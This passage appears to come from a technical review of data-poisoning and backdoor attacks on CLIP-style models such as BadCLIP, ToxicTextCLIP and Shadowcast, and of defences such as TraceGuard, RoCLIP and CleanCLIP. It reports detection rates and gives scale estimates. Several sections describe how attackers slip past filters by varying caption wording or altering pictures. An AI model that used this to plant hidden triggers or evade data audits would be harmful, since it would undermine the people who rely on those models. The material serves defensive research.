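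The detector also found that 798 pictures of birthday cakes, about 0.03% of the original dataset, had the same caption. Huang and colleagues suspected an accidental backdoor. They searched for a pattern that would make CLIP give the cake caption to other pictures, and found one that worked 92% of the time on their own model. Another worked 99% of the time on a public model trained on Conceptual 12M. These results suggest a backdoor but don't prove one, because a pattern designed for a particular model can fool it without any poisoning, as the BadCLIP patch partly does. The finding still matters for repairs like CleanCLIP, which need clean data, because pairs that no attacker has touched can contain misleading repetitions.

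In Li and colleagues' tests, the same detector removed only 4.8% of the poisoned pairs in the patch attack, about the same as random removal, and averaged 7.4% across the 19 configurations. One possible reason is that poisoned pictures can be distinguished from clean ones only after a model has learned the trigger, and a model trained on 100,000 pairs may learn it less reliably than one trained on 2.3 million.

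### Comparing pairs with one another

Li and colleagues propose a filter called TraceGuard, which uses OpenAI's published CLIP encoders to check a dataset before training. One false pair can look harmless, but an attack needs many examples that push the model in the same direction, and the filter looks for signs of this.

One sign is a caption that does not fit the captions of similar pictures. For pair $i$, let $N(i)$ be the ten pictures most similar to $x_i$. The *neighbour support* is

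$$S(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\cos\big(g(t_i),g(t_j)\big).$$

The BadCLIP++ caption "a red bicycle a ripe yellow banana against a brick wall" has lower support because the most similar pictures show bicycles and their captions don't mention bananas. TraceGuard also deletes short phrases one at a time and measures how much the support rises. If deleting "a ripe yellow banana" raises it from 0.55 to 0.75 (made-up numbers), that phrase is suspicious, especially if it recurs in other captions.

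Another measure compares a pair's neighbours among the pictures with its neighbours among the texts. In Shadowcast, an altered picture of Biden has features like those of Trump pictures, so its neighbours are pictures of Trump, while its caption's neighbours are captions about Biden. A similarity filter can miss this mismatch because the picture and the caption both still match a politician. This measure alone identified 90% of Shadowcast's poisons at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean examples.

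TraceGuard combines six measures into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It chooses a cutoff where this count drops, then searches for uncommon phrases that many of the suspicious examples share. This search can flag examples that ranked lower and clear others that ranked high for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The filter doesn't need the poisoning rate as an input.

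Across the 19 configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. After training on the remaining data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 configurations. Two of the configurations used CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder, which were originally attacks on image-only encoders. Li and colleagues gave each picture a caption with its class name so that TraceGuard could compare pictures with text. PoisonedEncoder's success rate then fell from 100% to 0%, but CorruptEncoder had succeeded only 0.02% of the time even without the defence. The method carries over to these pictures only because someone has labelled them, so it would not carry over to an unlabelled web scrape.

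Li and colleagues also report several failures:

- An attacker who knows about TraceGuard can vary the wording. With two alternative phrasings in the text-guided backdoor, the share of poisons removed fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The same trick did not help BadCLIP++. Changing its pictures as well hid nearly all the poisons, but the attack then worked only 8% of the time even without a defence.
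- When the researchers varied the poisoning rate of BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed every poison at all four rates they tested between 0% and 5%. In the main test, it had found all of them at a rate of about 0.3% (calculated from the removal figures), so the result seems to depend heavily on the particular dataset.
- With one CLIP encoder, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons, and with another it found 1%.
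- On datasets without any poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples, and 20% when the data came from several sources. In that mixture it discarded 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions.

A defender can't tell from what the filter removes whether an attack took place, and the filter may remove much more from one source than from another.

### Attacks that withstand defences

BadCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP withstand different defences. Li and colleagues tested both attacks on 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions. Before filtering with TraceGuard, BadCLIP succeeded about 70% of the time and ToxicTextCLIP 93% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points each defence lowered the success rate, compared with an undefended model trained under the same conditions.

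| Defence | BadCLIP | ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter | 69.5 | 46.1 |
| Local density (Huang and colleagues) | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| RoCLIP | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| CleanCLIP | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| TraceGuard | 69.7 | −0.9 |

No defence in the table stopped both attacks. RoCLIP almost eliminated ToxicTextCLIP but lowered clean accuracy by 18 points, and it had no effect on BadCLIP. The BadCLIP result is hard to interpret because the figures show only the change, and an attack that had already failed under RoCLIP's training conditions would also show no change. The CleanCLIP result is more reliable because the BadCLIP paper reports a similar drop, of about nine points.

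TraceGuard removed 91% of ToxicTextCLIP's poisons, yet the attack worked slightly better afterwards. In a separate run, removing every poison reduced the attack's success rate from 81% to 1.6%, but removing only those that TraceGuard had found reduced it to 79%. A defence can therefore detect most poisons and still fail to stop the attack, because the few it misses can be enough.

### From test sets to real training sets

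The datasets used to test these defences were much smaller than CLIP's 400 million pairs or the roughly one billion that Google used for ALIGN, a similar model.

| Defence | Largest dataset tested | CLIP's dataset is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity filter (Yang and colleagues) | About 161,000 pairs | 2,500 |
| TraceGuard | 591,753 examples | 680 |
| RoCLIP | 1 million pairs | 400 |
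| CleanCLIP, poisoned from scratch | 3 million pairs | 130 |
| Local density | Up to 12 million pairs | 33 |

Similarity filtering is practical at web scale, since LAION used it to build LAION-400M. TraceGuard would take more work. On its largest dataset, computing the embeddings and first scores took 79 to 107 minutes. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so 400 million would take five to seven weeks on the same hardware, not counting the later steps. A large laboratory could divide this work among more machines.

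The loss of clean data would also grow. Removing 5.4% of 400 million pairs would discard about 22 million. Li and colleagues' filter would have to find perhaps a thousand poisoned pairs among the 400 million, a far lower poisoning rate than any they tested.

Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 copies of the poison for each target picture in LAION-400M. Even if TraceGuard still removed 98.4% of them, 16 would remain. Whether 16 copies could do harm depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data, which is unsettled.
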